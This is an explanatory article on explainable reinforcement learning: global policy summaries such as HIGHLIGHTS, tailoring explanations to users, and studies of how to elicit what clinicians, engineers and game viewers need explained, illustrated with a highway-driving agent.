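# Finding out what users of reinforcement-learning agents need explained, and tailoring global explanations to them

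## Policies, global explanations and three ways of tailoring them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and Atari games. What the agent learns is usually stored in a neural network that nobody can read directly, which is a problem for people who have to approve the agent, repair it or ride in a vehicle it controls. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make the agent's behaviour understandable. The field has grown large, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Most of its methods give every reader the same explanation, which the researchers chose. In a smaller body of work, researchers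 first find out what the people who need an explanation have to know about the agent, then tailor the explanation to those needs.

### One car on a highway

The example throughout is HighwayEnv, a driving simulator in which the agent controls one car, shown as a green rectangle, among other cars shown in blue. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) chose it for the user studies in *ASQ-IT* partly because people understand the scene with very little instruction. By default, the road has four lanes, a drive lasts 40 seconds and the agent makes one decision per second, according to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* documentation.

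A state describes the situation at one moment: the car's lane and speed, and where the nearby cars are. An action is something the agent can do in that state. The Farama Foundation lists five: move one lane left, move one lane right, go faster, go slower, or carry on as before. After each action, the simulator produces a new state and a reward. A collision subtracts 1 point. Speed adds up to 0.4, increasing linearly from 0 at 20 metres per second to 0.4 at 30, and being in the rightmost lane adds 0.1. A car travelling at 25 metres per second in the rightmost lane therefore receives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for that second, before the simulator rescales the total. The designer chooses these weights, and Amitai and colleagues trained several highway agents with different weights, which gave the cars different goals.

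A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The policy is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. As the agent follows its policy, it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through and actions it takes.

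One more quantity matters for what follows. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent corrects this estimate after every step. The update, as Saulières gives it, is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent's estimate for "go faster" is 3.6, it speeds up and earns 0.5, and the best Q-value in the new state is 4.0. With γ = 0.9 the evidence points to 0.5 + 3.6 = 4.1. With α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 3.65. After many thousands of such corrections the agent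 can drive by taking whichever action has the highest Q-value.

### Explaining one decision, or the whole policy

A local explanation covers one decision in one state, such as why the car moved left at a particular moment. A method might highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the choice, or split the Q-value into its collision, speed and lane components to show which of them made the difference. A global explanation describes the policy's behaviour across many states, such as how the car overtakes or what it does when traffic closes in.

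Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, illustrate the difference between local and global explanations with a medical example. A local explanation gives the reasons an agent prescribed a drug to a particular patient, whereas a global one shows the treatment the agent would give each of a range of patients. Local explanations also mostly come after the event, but a person deciding whether to use an agent at all needs an explanation beforehand. There is some sign that users want this. Amitai (2023), in *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations*, cites a study in which clinicians preferred an overall understanding of a model at the outset to judging its decisions one by one.

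Every global explanation has to leave out nearly everything an agent does, and methods differ in how they do this. Simply letting people watch the agent works badly because most of its behaviour is dull. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour, for example, and viewers give up or stop paying attention before anything revealing happens. Listing the action for every state is no better, since even a four-lane road with a few cars has more states than anyone could read through.

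### Three families of global explanation

Amitai and Amir (2024), in *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods into three families.

Some global explanations represent the policy, or the decision process underneath it, in a form that people can read. Often this is a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that developers train to imitate the policy. A tree for highway driving might check whether the car ahead is within 20 metres, then whether the left lane is free, and then give an action. Other surrogates are graphs, in which each node is a group of similar states where the agent acts alike and each arrow gives the probability of moving between groups. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates, half of them decision trees, and another 54 that make the policy itself readable from the start. Researchers usually check a surrogate's fidelity,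 meaning how often it agrees with the policy it imitates. High fidelity can be misleading in highway driving because most seconds are uneventful, so a tree could match 98% of the car's decisions and still be wrong in the seconds before a crash.

Rule-based methods describe the policy through logical conditions, such as "if a car is close ahead and the left lane is free, move left". The conditions are predicates, which are true-or-false properties of a state, such as "the car is in lane 1". *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (2022) extracts such rules from an agent that moves around a small grid. The paper reports that a person first had to craft the features by hand, that a global set of rules can miss the nuance of particular decisions, and that adding rules to recover that nuance soon produces more than a reader can take in.

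The remaining family is the policy summary, a small set of selected examples of the agent's behaviour, usually short video clips. Viewers see the whole scene and can notice things that no designer thought to put into a rule. But they have to generalise for themselves, for example from five clips to every situation the car will meet.

These families overlap, and Saulières reports no consensus on how to classify the field. For example, one method finds "landmarks", conditions that an agent must satisfy on the way to its goal. Amitai and colleagues classify it as rule extraction, while Saulières classifies it as a policy summary. A newer system, described in *From Actions to Words* (2025), summarizes the whole policy in ordinary language instead of clips. In a study with 200 participants, 75.5% preferred its text to a leading clip-based summary, and the text worked at least as well when people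 had to identify an agent from its description. The second result is more useful because people can like an explanation without learning much from it.

### HIGHLIGHTS, the standard policy summary

The best-known way of choosing clips comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, and later studies often use it as the baseline to beat. The idea is to show the moments when the agent's choice matters most. For each state s, the algorithm computes an importance score:

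I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are both taken over the actions available in s, so the score is the difference between the agent's estimated values for the best and worst of those actions. Two highway states with made-up Q-values illustrate this. In the first, the road is open. In the second, a slow car is close ahead, the left lane is free and another car is alongside on the right.

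| Action | Open road | Slow car close ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Carry on | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Move right | 4.3 | −0.8 |
| Go faster | 4.4 | −0.9 |
| Go slower | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| **Importance** | 4.4 − 4.0 = **0.4** | 3.9 − (−0.9) = **4.8** |

On the open road, the car's choice of action makes little difference. Behind the slow car, two of the five actions lead to a good outcome and the other three lead to a crash or near-crash, so this state goes into the summary.

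HIGHLIGHTS selects states while the agent runs in simulation. At each step it scores the current state and adds it to the summary if there is room. If the summary is full, the state replaces the lowest-scoring entry, provided its own score is higher. The algorithm then records the states just before and after, because a viewer learns little from a single frame, and waits for a set number of steps so that clips do not overlap. Amir and Amir used five clips from 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man. Each clip had 40 states, the last ten of which came after the important moment. These settings would need to change for highway driving, because at one decision per second a 40-state clip would cover an entire default drive.

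A summary built this way can include near-identical scenes, such as five escapes from five slow cars. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, reduces this repetition by comparing each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary and keeping the one with the higher score. A lower-scoring state can then stay in the summary if no similar state with a higher score replaces it.

To test the method, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, so that they knew which played best. They showed 40 people pairs of summaries and asked which agent they would want to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct pick. The odds of picking the better agent were about twelve times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The opening clips misled viewers, who seem to have taken the best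 agent's early risks for bad play. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but a second experiment, with 48 people, found it for all three. In that experiment, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair and made no significant difference on the other two.

Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they were right. On the pair where HIGHLIGHTS clearly helped in the first experiment, they felt no more confident with it than with random clips. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary cannot tell what it left out.

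The score has weaknesses that its inventors acknowledge. It depends on the worst action, even if no competent agent would consider it. For example, if another car is alongside on the right of an otherwise open road, the Q-value of "move right" might drop to −0.9 while those of all other actions stay at 4 or above. If the best action has a value of 4.4, the importance is 5.3, higher than for the real emergency in the table, although the agent only has to avoid swerving into the other car. The score also relies on the agent's own Q-values, which may be poor if the agent is badly trained. Finally, the summary doesn't show how often the situations in it occur.

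### Three people, one car

Whether this matters depends on who is watching. For example, a safety assessor, a developer and a passenger might each be shown the same five clips of the highway car.

The assessor wants to know where the car is dangerous and how often it gets into those situations. Suppose in training the car rarely met a driver who braked hard, so its Q-values for that state are all around 4. The state's importance score is then close to zero, and HIGHLIGHTS will leave out a hazard the assessor is looking for because the agent has not learned that it is a hazard. A summary for the assessor has to use another measure of danger and include how often the dangerous situations occur.

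The developer needs to know whether the reward produces the driving that the team intended. By default, the simulator neither rewards nor penalizes lane changes, so a policy might weave between lanes for tiny gains. Each of those lane changes is low-stakes and scores low, but the developer would want to fix the weaving. If the team has two versions of the car, the most useful clips are probably those where the versions act differently. Amitai gives an example from this simulator in which two agents start from the same state, and one stays in the top lane while the other moves toward the bottom one.

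A passenger needs to recognise the situations that the car handles badly, early enough to take the wheel, and has no use for reward weights.

Amir and colleagues expected this. In a position paper, they hypothesized that the right summary depends on the user's goal and expertise, and that someone looking for an agent's blind spots needs to see different states from someone choosing between two agents. They also suggest that some requirements apply to all users, such as reasonable length and good coverage of the states users care about, so a tailored summary need not be designed entirely anew. But the bigger problem may be who chooses the explanations. Amitai thinks explainability research pays too little attention to what users need and risks producing explanations that help only the people who designed the algorithms.

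### Three kinds of tailoring

An explanation need is what a person must know about the agent to make a particular decision or do a particular job. Elicitation means identifying these needs through interviews, observation, question lists, prototypes or tests. Tailoring means changing an explanation's content or form to suit the needs identified. There are three kinds of tailoring, and each requires different information.

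**Tailoring to a task or role** gives everyone who does the same job the same explanation. For example, all safety assessors see clips of dangerous states and are told how common those states are, while everyone choosing between two cars is shown where the cars' policies disagree. The designer needs to understand the job well but doesn't need to know anything about the individual user. If the designer misunderstands the assessors' job, every assessor gets a poorly tailored explanation.

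**Tailoring to a question** lets the user choose what to see. In the system that Amitai and colleagues built, a person can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4, watch them, and then narrow the request to clips where it stays behind another car the whole way. Users build their queries from menus of predicates, and the highway interface allows 30,000 different ones. The user doesn't depend on a designer's guess about what matters, but has to think of the right question. A passenger who has never imagined the car failing behind a hard-braking driver will not ask to see it.

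**Tailoring to what one person already believes** is a form of personalisation, which means using information about an individual to tailor something to them. Here the information is the person's mental model, meaning what they believe about how the agent behaves. Suppose a passenger is convinced that the car always returns to the right lane after overtaking. Five more clips of it doing so would teach them little, but one clip of it staying in the fast lane would show them that the belief is wrong. A passenger without that belief might be better served by seeing the usual behaviour first. Amir and colleagues sketch how a system could find out what a person believes. It would show them a simple summary, ask what the agent would do in situations the summary did not cover, and choose the next examples based on their answers.

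## How explanation needs are elicited for supervised models

Most methods for finding out what people need explained come from work on supervised models. A supervised model learns from examples that include the right answer, such as tissue images that doctors have labelled as cancerous or healthy, and then predicts the answer for new cases. A model that predicts a category is called a classifier. Researchers have asked designers, clinicians and engineers what they want to know about supervised models, and the responses depend a good deal on when and how the researchers ask.

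### The XAI question bank

An explanation answers a question, so one way to identify explanation needs is to collect questions. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built a list of typical questions called the XAI (explainable AI) question bank. They reviewed the explanation methods in the literature and worked out which questions each method could answer, then added questions about a model's training data, output and performance. The resulting list has nine categories. The example questions below are made up and concern a model that predicts which patients will need an unplanned hospital stay.

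| Category | Example question |
|---|---|
| Data | Which patients did the model learn from? |
| Output | What does a "high risk" score cover, and what should I do with it? |
| Performance | For which patients is the model often wrong? |
| How | What does the model take into account in general? |
| Why | Why is this patient at high risk? |
| Why not | Why didn't the model flag this patient, who looks ill to me? |
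| What if | What would the score be if she stopped smoking? |
| How to be that | What would have to change for her risk to be low? |
| How to still be this | How much could change without altering the prediction? |

A list built this way covers what the techniques can do, which may not be what people want. To find the difference, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all working on different AI products. Each interviewee chose a product whose users they knew well and listed as many of those users' questions as they could. The interviewers waited until then to show the categories on virtual cards and ask whether users raised questions like these. If there was time, the interviewee sorted the cards by priority.

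The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Another 22 made sense only for one product, such as a request for an article's summary. The remaining 24 revealed gaps in the categories: users wanted to know how the system would change over time, how they could change it themselves, what its terms meant, and how other users had fared with it.

The techniques also answered some questions on the list badly. "Why" questions came up for every product and often ranked at the top, usually because the model had done something unexpected. A surprised user wants to know why the expected result did not appear, but the interviewees found that techniques could answer "why" and not "why not". One, who worked on a sales-inventory tool, cited LIME, a popular technique that lists the features with the most influence on a prediction. LIME could show that a garment would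 not sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would do better. Questions about performance ranked at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. The interviewees doubted that an accuracy figure would help users, who wanted to know the model's limits and whether it was good enough for the job.

"What if" and "how to be that" questions also ranked low, and the interviewees could recall users asking only three of them. But few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and several interviewees thought of uses for them during the interview. Earlier research had suggested that people's demands change once they know a type of explanation exists. These questions may therefore have ranked low only because users had never seen such explanations. All of these results are second-hand, since designers at a single company were reporting what their users ask.

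### From questions to a design

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turns the question bank into a four-step procedure. A team collects users' questions, groups them and picks the most important groups, matches each group to a technique, then designs the explanation and checks it against what users wanted. Liao and colleagues tried the procedure on a real version of the hospital model in the table.

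The team collected questions by interviewing nine doctors and research nurses. The interviewers asked how they assess patients' risks now, then how an AI system might help, and then what they would want to understand about it before they felt comfortable using it. For each question a participant raised, the interviewers asked why the participant wanted to know and what a good answer would look like. The reasons matter because people ask the same question for different purposes. A doctor who asks why a patient is at high risk may be looking for something she has missed, choosing what to do next, or deciding whether to believe the prediction.

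The nine clinicians came up with 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each, and those with more experience of AI asked more and broader ones. All nine asked "why". Six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four about performance. The team also drew up five design requirements from the clinicians' reasons. These included helping clinicians determine the most actionable next steps for a patient and letting them judge how reliable a particular prediction was.

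The engineers and designers then used a table that pairs each category of question with techniques. For "why", they chose a ranked list of the patient's risk factors. For "how to be that", they chose the contrastive explanation method, an algorithm that finds which changes to a patient's features would lower the predicted risk the most. A pop-up panel showed the training data's source, size and gaps. The question about performance was harder to answer. The clinicians had asked which patients the model handles badly, but the engineers doubted that any general description of its weak spots would be reliable, so they displayed the model's uncertainty next to each patient's prediction instead of describing the model as a whole.

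The last step showed that the first design failed the requirement about next steps. It listed the risk factors that the contrastive method had found, and some of them, such as a past visit to the emergency department, can't be changed. One clinician had already complained in the interviews that they could hardly start calling everyone born in July. The engineers restricted the algorithm to factors that a doctor or patient can affect, and the team linked these to actions, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine or joining a programme to stop smoking.

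The first project illustrates why the reasons behind a question are worth recording, because the faulty design did answer "how to be that". It is weaker evidence for the procedure as a whole, because no second team designed the same system without the procedure, the company kept the results of the final user research confidential, and the team included several explainability researchers, which most product teams do not. In a second project, on crime analytics, users had to set up their own models as well as read predictions, and the nine categories do not cover their questions about the set-up.

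### What pathologists wanted to know beforehand

The designers at IBM mostly reported questions about single predictions, but a study of pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, found more demand for facts about the model as a whole. *Hello AI* (Cai et al., 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know at the outset what the model's strengths and limitations were and what its designers had optimized it for. They also asked about its "point of view", by analogy with a colleague who gives a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague has strict standards can allow for that when the two disagree, and the pathologists wanted to be able to do the same with the model.

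*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) adds that the doctors in this study wanted a primer on AI. They already understood from other clinical technology that the output would not be perfect, and they could list cases on which they would test the model. They wanted to know its specific limitations so that they could anticipate them while making decisions.

These findings are more consistent with the IBM interviews than they first appear. The designers had noticed that people ask about data and output when they start using a system, and ask "why" in daily work after a strange result. Researchers who interview only established users will probably hear too little about the facts people want before using a system. Neither study tested whether people who got the facts they asked for made better decisions.

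### Knowledge and goals in place of roles

Many researchers sort people by role, such as developer or end user, or place them on a scale from novice to expert, and then infer what each group needs. Suresh and colleagues object that this conflates what a person knows with what they want. The "consumers" of a medical model include both doctors and patients, who know very different things and need different explanations. An auditor may want the same detailed view of a model's features as its developer while knowing much less about machine learning.

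Their framework describes people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (textbook theory), instrumental (how to use the tools) or personal (lived experience), and each type can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the social setting. Needs have three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, which include debugging a model, justifying a decision to someone else and contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks, such as assessing whether one prediction is reliable or learning the model's strengths and limitations. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, checking a prediction's reliability helps a doctor decide whether to act on it and helps a patient challenge it.

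In the highway example, two safety assessors might have the same objective and tasks but different backgrounds. One, a former driving instructor, may spot a dangerous gap in a two-second clip. The same clip may mean little to the other, a statistician, who would learn more from a table of how often such gaps occur. An explanation tailored only to their role would suit one better than the other.

Suresh and colleagues applied the framework to 58 papers on interpretability and found that it could consistently describe the people and needs in them, so its vocabulary is broad enough. This does not show whether teams that use the framework build better explanations, and someone still has to find out what the people who need the explanations know and want.

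### Turning needs into requirements

"Doctors want to understand the prediction" is too vague for a developer to build or test. Requirements engineering, a part of software engineering, deals with this problem by eliciting the requirements for a system, writing them down precisely (specification) and checking that they are right (validation). *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early definition by Köhl and colleagues, under which an explainability requirement must name the people who need the explanation, the context, what they have to understand, and which aspect of it. For the hospital model, a testable requirement might read: "When the system flags a patient, it must show the ward doctor the three changeable factors that raise the risk most."

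Even professionals find it difficult to arrive at such a sentence. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) had eight practitioners at Daimler Truck try out established techniques while thinking aloud. They worked on Active Side Guard Assist, a driver-assistance feature covered by a UN regulation on detecting cyclists in the blind spot. To elicit requirements, one group used interviews, another brainstormed, and a third broke the task into steps to see where explanations belonged. The researchers and participants merged the results into one document, and the practitioners then regrouped to specify the requirements and later to validate them.

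The problems began because participants understood the word "explanation" differently depending on their background. Brainstorming drifted towards performance and safety, which were more familiar and easier to measure. The group analysing the task could not tell where in the workflow an explanation should go. The explanation requirements that participants wrote down overlapped with those about fairness and transparency, and nobody was sure how to make them measurable. By the validation step, many discussions were about wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone understand the system. Habiba and colleagues conclude that vagueness at the start of the process carries through to the end.

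These results are preliminary, and two or three people per technique are too few to establish which technique is best. The participants were engineers and researchers rather than lorry drivers, so the study shows that people who build such systems struggle to specify explanations, but not what drivers would have asked for. It does fill a gap, because most earlier work deals with a single step of the process. Among the work that supports particular activities, Habiba and colleagues cite a 2025 case study by Taylor and colleagues on eliciting explainability requirements for safety-critical systems in the nuclear industry.

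Other researchers are working on how to word explainability requirements. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) draws on a literature review, interviews with developers and a survey to offer a guideline and a step-by-step workflow for writing requirements that a team can verify. These should help teams specify and validate requirements, but a well-written requirement is of little use if it describes the wrong need.

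### Needs that people cannot state

Interviews and question lists rely on people being able to say what they need, which they sometimes can. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2025) compared interviews, focus groups and surveys at a large German IT consultancy and found interviews the most efficient. But the study concerned personnel-management software, which is easier to picture than a neural network, and it did not compare these methods with watching people at work.

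Sporsem and colleagues describe a case in which asking users what they needed failed, in a paper whose earlier version was titled *Clinicians don't know what explanations they need*. They spent 18 months following a Norwegian team whose model predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers began by asking clinicians what kind of explanation would make them trust the model, but the clinicians could not answer. They had little experience of AI and found it hard to discuss in the abstract, and mock-ups did not help.

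The team gave the clinicians the prediction with no explanation and waited for questions. They had none about the first infant, because the model predicted a 1% risk and they agreed. The model also predicted 1% for the second infant, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried. A specialist asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video, to find out if they were "thinking alike". Her question was the team's first clue to what the clinicians needed explained, because she wanted to compare the model's judgement with her own and did not ask how the model worked.

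The team then spent three days observing the clinic, where they saw three clinicians disagree about a video. The one who had noticed signs of cerebral palsy replayed a ten-second snippet, pointing and making noises but hardly describing what she saw, until the other two saw them too. For the third infant, the developers therefore produced a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could go straight to the suspicious moments and judge for themselves. The model estimated this infant's overall risk at 8%, mostly because of the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed those seconds, noticed a clenched fist, and explained that this was usually a coincidence without other signs.

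The developers had expected to need techniques such as LIME. They later realized that they themselves had wanted to know about the model's inner workings and had assumed the clinicians did too. An interview based on that assumption might have produced many questions about features without uncovering the need for the graph.

This result should be treated with caution because it comes from one clinic, three clinicians and nine infants, and two of the researchers were also among the project members being studied. More importantly, the team observed that clinicians used and trusted the graph, not that they judged infants more accurately. For the eighth infant, the model predicted a 76% risk where the clinicians saw little. The specialist first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and ran a further assessment, on which the infant did poorly, and the clinicians decided to keep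 a closer watch. That may have been good medicine or too much deference to a wrong prediction. Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge the risk of too much deference, since clinicians who compare their reasoning with the model's may come to believe that it reasons as they do.

The nine clinicians interviewed about the hospital model had not seen a working system either, yet they produced 54 questions. One difference is that their interviewers asked for questions about a task the clinicians could already describe, whereas the Norwegian team asked for explanations of a judgement that even specialists make partly by gut feeling. The questions were also not enough by themselves. They showed that doctors wanted to know how to lower a patient's risk, but the hospital team needed a draft of the screen to find out that a list of unchangeable factors was useless. Asking people seems to work fairly well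 for finding out what an explanation should be about, but less well for finding out what form it should take.

### What the alternatives cost

Scenarios take the least work of the alternatives, because a team can use them before it has built anything. The interviewer describes a situation in which someone uses the system and asks what that person would want to know. Liao and colleagues suggest scenarios or rough prototypes for very new kinds of system, though they did not need either in the hospital project. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) uses only use cases, which are documents that describe how a user and a system interact. That study had 13 participants and examined whether it is feasible to elicit needs from documents. Finding the needs that would emerge in real use is harder, and the failure of the mock-ups in Norway suggests that descriptions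 and drawings may not be enough when the technology is unfamiliar.

A working prototype gives people something real to react to, but it requires a trained model and permission to use it. In Norway, the head of the clinic allowed the team to include up to ten infants, and the team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment. Unexplained predictions might also have permanently discouraged the clinicians from using the system. The team considered building several explanations and comparing them in a laboratory instead, but rejected the idea as too expensive.

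Observation is the slowest method. Three days in the clinic were enough to inspire the graph, but the researchers' own fieldwork took 73 hours. One person did all of it, wearing hospital scrubs, because the setting was too delicate for more observers. Observation also requires skills that data scientists rarely learn. Users spend more time too, since replaying the suspicious parts of a video takes longer than reading a score.

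Even a team with the resources to use both methods depends on which cases arise. Nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so the model and the clinicians mostly agreed, and the developers did not see what happened in a serious disagreement until the eighth of their nine infants.

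## Eliciting needs from the users of a reinforcement-learning agent

A team with a simulated agent does not have to wait for revealing cases as the Norwegian developers did, because it can run the agent for thousands of drives and choose which ones to show people. But eliciting needs is harder with an agent than with a classifier, which gives one answer about one case. An agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Someone watching the highway car may want to ask about one lane change, how the car overtakes in general, or what it will do in ten seconds. They may also miss the event most worth asking about.

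In a workable five-step procedure, the team identifies the decision the person has to make, shows them the agent acting, collects their questions, sorts the questions, and writes each need as a checkable requirement. Most of the evidence for these steps comes from four studies, none of which carried out all five. Only one, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), showed a trained agent to professionals making the kind of decision they make at work. The researchers observed intensive-care clinicians using a system that recommends treatments, and believed their study was among the first of its kind.

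### Identify the decision

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The doses are easy to get wrong. The AI Clinician, a well-known reinforcement-learning system, recommends doses of both for four hours at a time. It uses vital signs and laboratory results to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then picks the action with the highest Q-value from 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The Q-values are based on rewards that depend on whether patients survive.

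Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt this system from the records of 18,143 patients. They asked 24 clinicians to choose treatments for four of these patients while thinking aloud. Each clinician treated the first patient without a recommendation and the second with a recommendation in words. For the third, a chart also showed which measurements had most influenced the patient's assignment to a state. For the fourth, the chart showed five possible treatments ranked by estimated value. The researchers picked moments when the AI disagreed with what clinicians had usually done.

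Earlier research had suggested that clinicians would either accept or reject each recommendation. Only three of the 24 clinicians behaved like this. Seven ignored the AI throughout, and two followed at least part of its advice every time. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or agreeing with the vasopressor but giving fluids first and waiting a couple of hours to see if they worked.

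The clinicians were therefore deciding which parts of a recommendation to follow, and when. The chart of influential measurements helped little with this, because it explained why the patient was in a particular state but not why that state called for a particular treatment. One clinician asked why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, would lead to fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart didn't explain this, and the clinician went against the AI. The ranked treatments helped more because clinicians could compare several options and find a compromise.

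A team that relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed this. Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with words alone. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. The explanations evidently did not change what most clinicians did, though more agreement would not necessarily have been better, since nobody knows the right treatment for these patients.

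The highway car's safety assessor may also have more than two options, such as approving the car for light traffic only. They would then need to know how its driving changes as traffic increases, and asking whether they trust the car would not reveal that need.

### Show the agent acting

People can ask more specific questions once they have seen an agent act, but they miss a lot while watching. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, using StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies, send out scouts and fight. They paired up 20 students who knew the game, excluding computer scientists. Each pair watched a 16-minute recording of a match and tried to work out how an AI player made its decisions. The pairs could pause, rewind and inspect any part of the map, and they wrote down every event they thought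 critical to the outcome.

Eight of the ten pairs listed the building of a new base as critical at least three times each. The match had eight such events, but only one pair recorded them all. The researchers traced nine of the omissions to a distraction, which in eight cases was soldiers fighting or about to fight. Pairs also stopped recording scouting once the fighting began, although the scouting continued and they considered it important. Some even missed a new base 90 seconds into the match, when the game had only 13 objects.

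A team that plays long recordings of the highway car would probably hear a lot about near-crashes and little about needless lane changes. Short clips should help if they include ordinary driving as well as emergencies. If the team shows only the clips that HIGHLIGHTS ranks as important, it has already decided what people will ask about. Viewers should also be able to rewind, though this takes time. The pair that rewound most spent 61 minutes on the 16-minute match, while pairs that did not rewind took 21 to 30 minutes.

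An unusual weakness of the StarCraft study is that its "AI" was a human professional. Penney and colleagues could not find an agent that played well enough, so they hid the players' names and told participants that one player was a program with some flaws. Participants generally believed this, so the results concern people who thought they were watching an agent. A real agent might behave more strangely and prompt different questions.

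### Collect the questions people ask

The pairs asked each other 202 questions aloud during the match. The researchers sorted these questions into the types in the table below, which also gives made-up equivalents for the highway car.

| Type of question | Number | Highway equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening, or what happened? | 148 | Is it in lane 2 now? |
| What could happen? | 16 | What will it do if that car pulls out? |
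| Why did it do that? | 14 | Why did it move left? |
| How does one do this? | 9 | Do you have to slow down before changing lanes? |
| How good was that action? | 8 | Was overtaking there worth the risk? |
| Why didn't it do something else? | 7 | Why didn't it brake? |

"What" questions made up 73% of the total and the two kinds of "why" question about 10%. At IBM, by contrast, designers reported "why" questions for every product. One explanation is that a classifier's user can see what the classifier did, because the output is a label or a score, whereas someone watching an agent first has to work out what it is doing.

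The proportion of "what" questions does not depend much on the two pairs who asked 140 of the 202 questions. The other eight pairs asked 62, of which 45, again 73%, were "what" questions. A bigger concern is that participants were asking each other. Penney and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have asked questions they thought their partner couldn't answer, and a fellow student is unlikely to know why a program did something. The study may therefore understate the demand for "why" explanations. About half of the "why" questions participants did ask followed something unexpected, which agrees with the IBM interviews.

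In many of the "what" questions, participants wanted more than a running commentary. In 21 of them, they wanted details they had to look for, such as what a player was currently building. Another 15 were about the past, such as when a player had started a building, and 12 were about the overall situation, such as what was going on in one corner of the map. A clip that begins in the middle of the action doesn't answer questions about the past, so the highway team may need to add a caption describing what led up to it.

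Expert commentators are another source of questions, because they answer what an audience wants to know before anyone asks. In two professionally narrated matches, answers to "what" questions made up 54% and 48% of the explanations. A companion study from the same research group, *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017), examined how these commentators find information and assess players, and classified the implicit questions they answer. A highway team might similarly ask a driving instructor to narrate clips of the car.

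### From free text to menus in ASQ-IT

Questions that people ask while watching an agent are mostly about the scene on the screen. Amitai and colleagues ran pilot studies to find out which behaviours people would look for if they could ask to see anything, before settling on the design of ASQ-IT, the query system for the highway car. The studies used the highway and Frogger, an Atari game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between floating logs. Participants described in their own words which behaviours they would consider problematic, which they would consider positive, and which they would be curious to see.

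The answers showed what interested people, but they varied in detail and were often too ambiguous for a program to search for. For example, one participant wanted to see that the frog "takes time before jumping on a log", which doesn't specify how long it should wait. Another wrote that the frog "gets across the obstacle the fastest", without naming the obstacle or what the frog should be faster than. A third asked for the frog to manoeuvre through the road, which describes almost any successful crossing.

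The designers then taught participants a template that required a start state and an end state. Participants could also add states in between or rule out actions. The request "the frog crosses the river without turning back" became a clip that starts with the frog before the river, ends with it above the river and never includes the action "down". To fill in the template, participants had to decide what they meant by "turning back", and their queries became better defined.

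But participants still had to type these queries into text boxes and could mistype them. The designers replaced the boxes with drop-down menus, which limited the possible queries and took less mental effort, and refined the menus in more pilots. People in the pilots often asked which lane the highway car was in and where it was relative to other cars, so the designers gave the menus predicates for lanes and for positions such as "behind" and "in front of".

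In a later study, 40 participants with no special training used the finished system, and the researchers then asked them what was missing from its menus. They mostly wanted to specify the car's speed, its distance from other cars, where those cars were, and how long the clips should be. They were most interested in critical situations, and wanted to see the car deal with obstacles, merging lanes and emergency vehicles, and avoid other cars that braked or accelerated.

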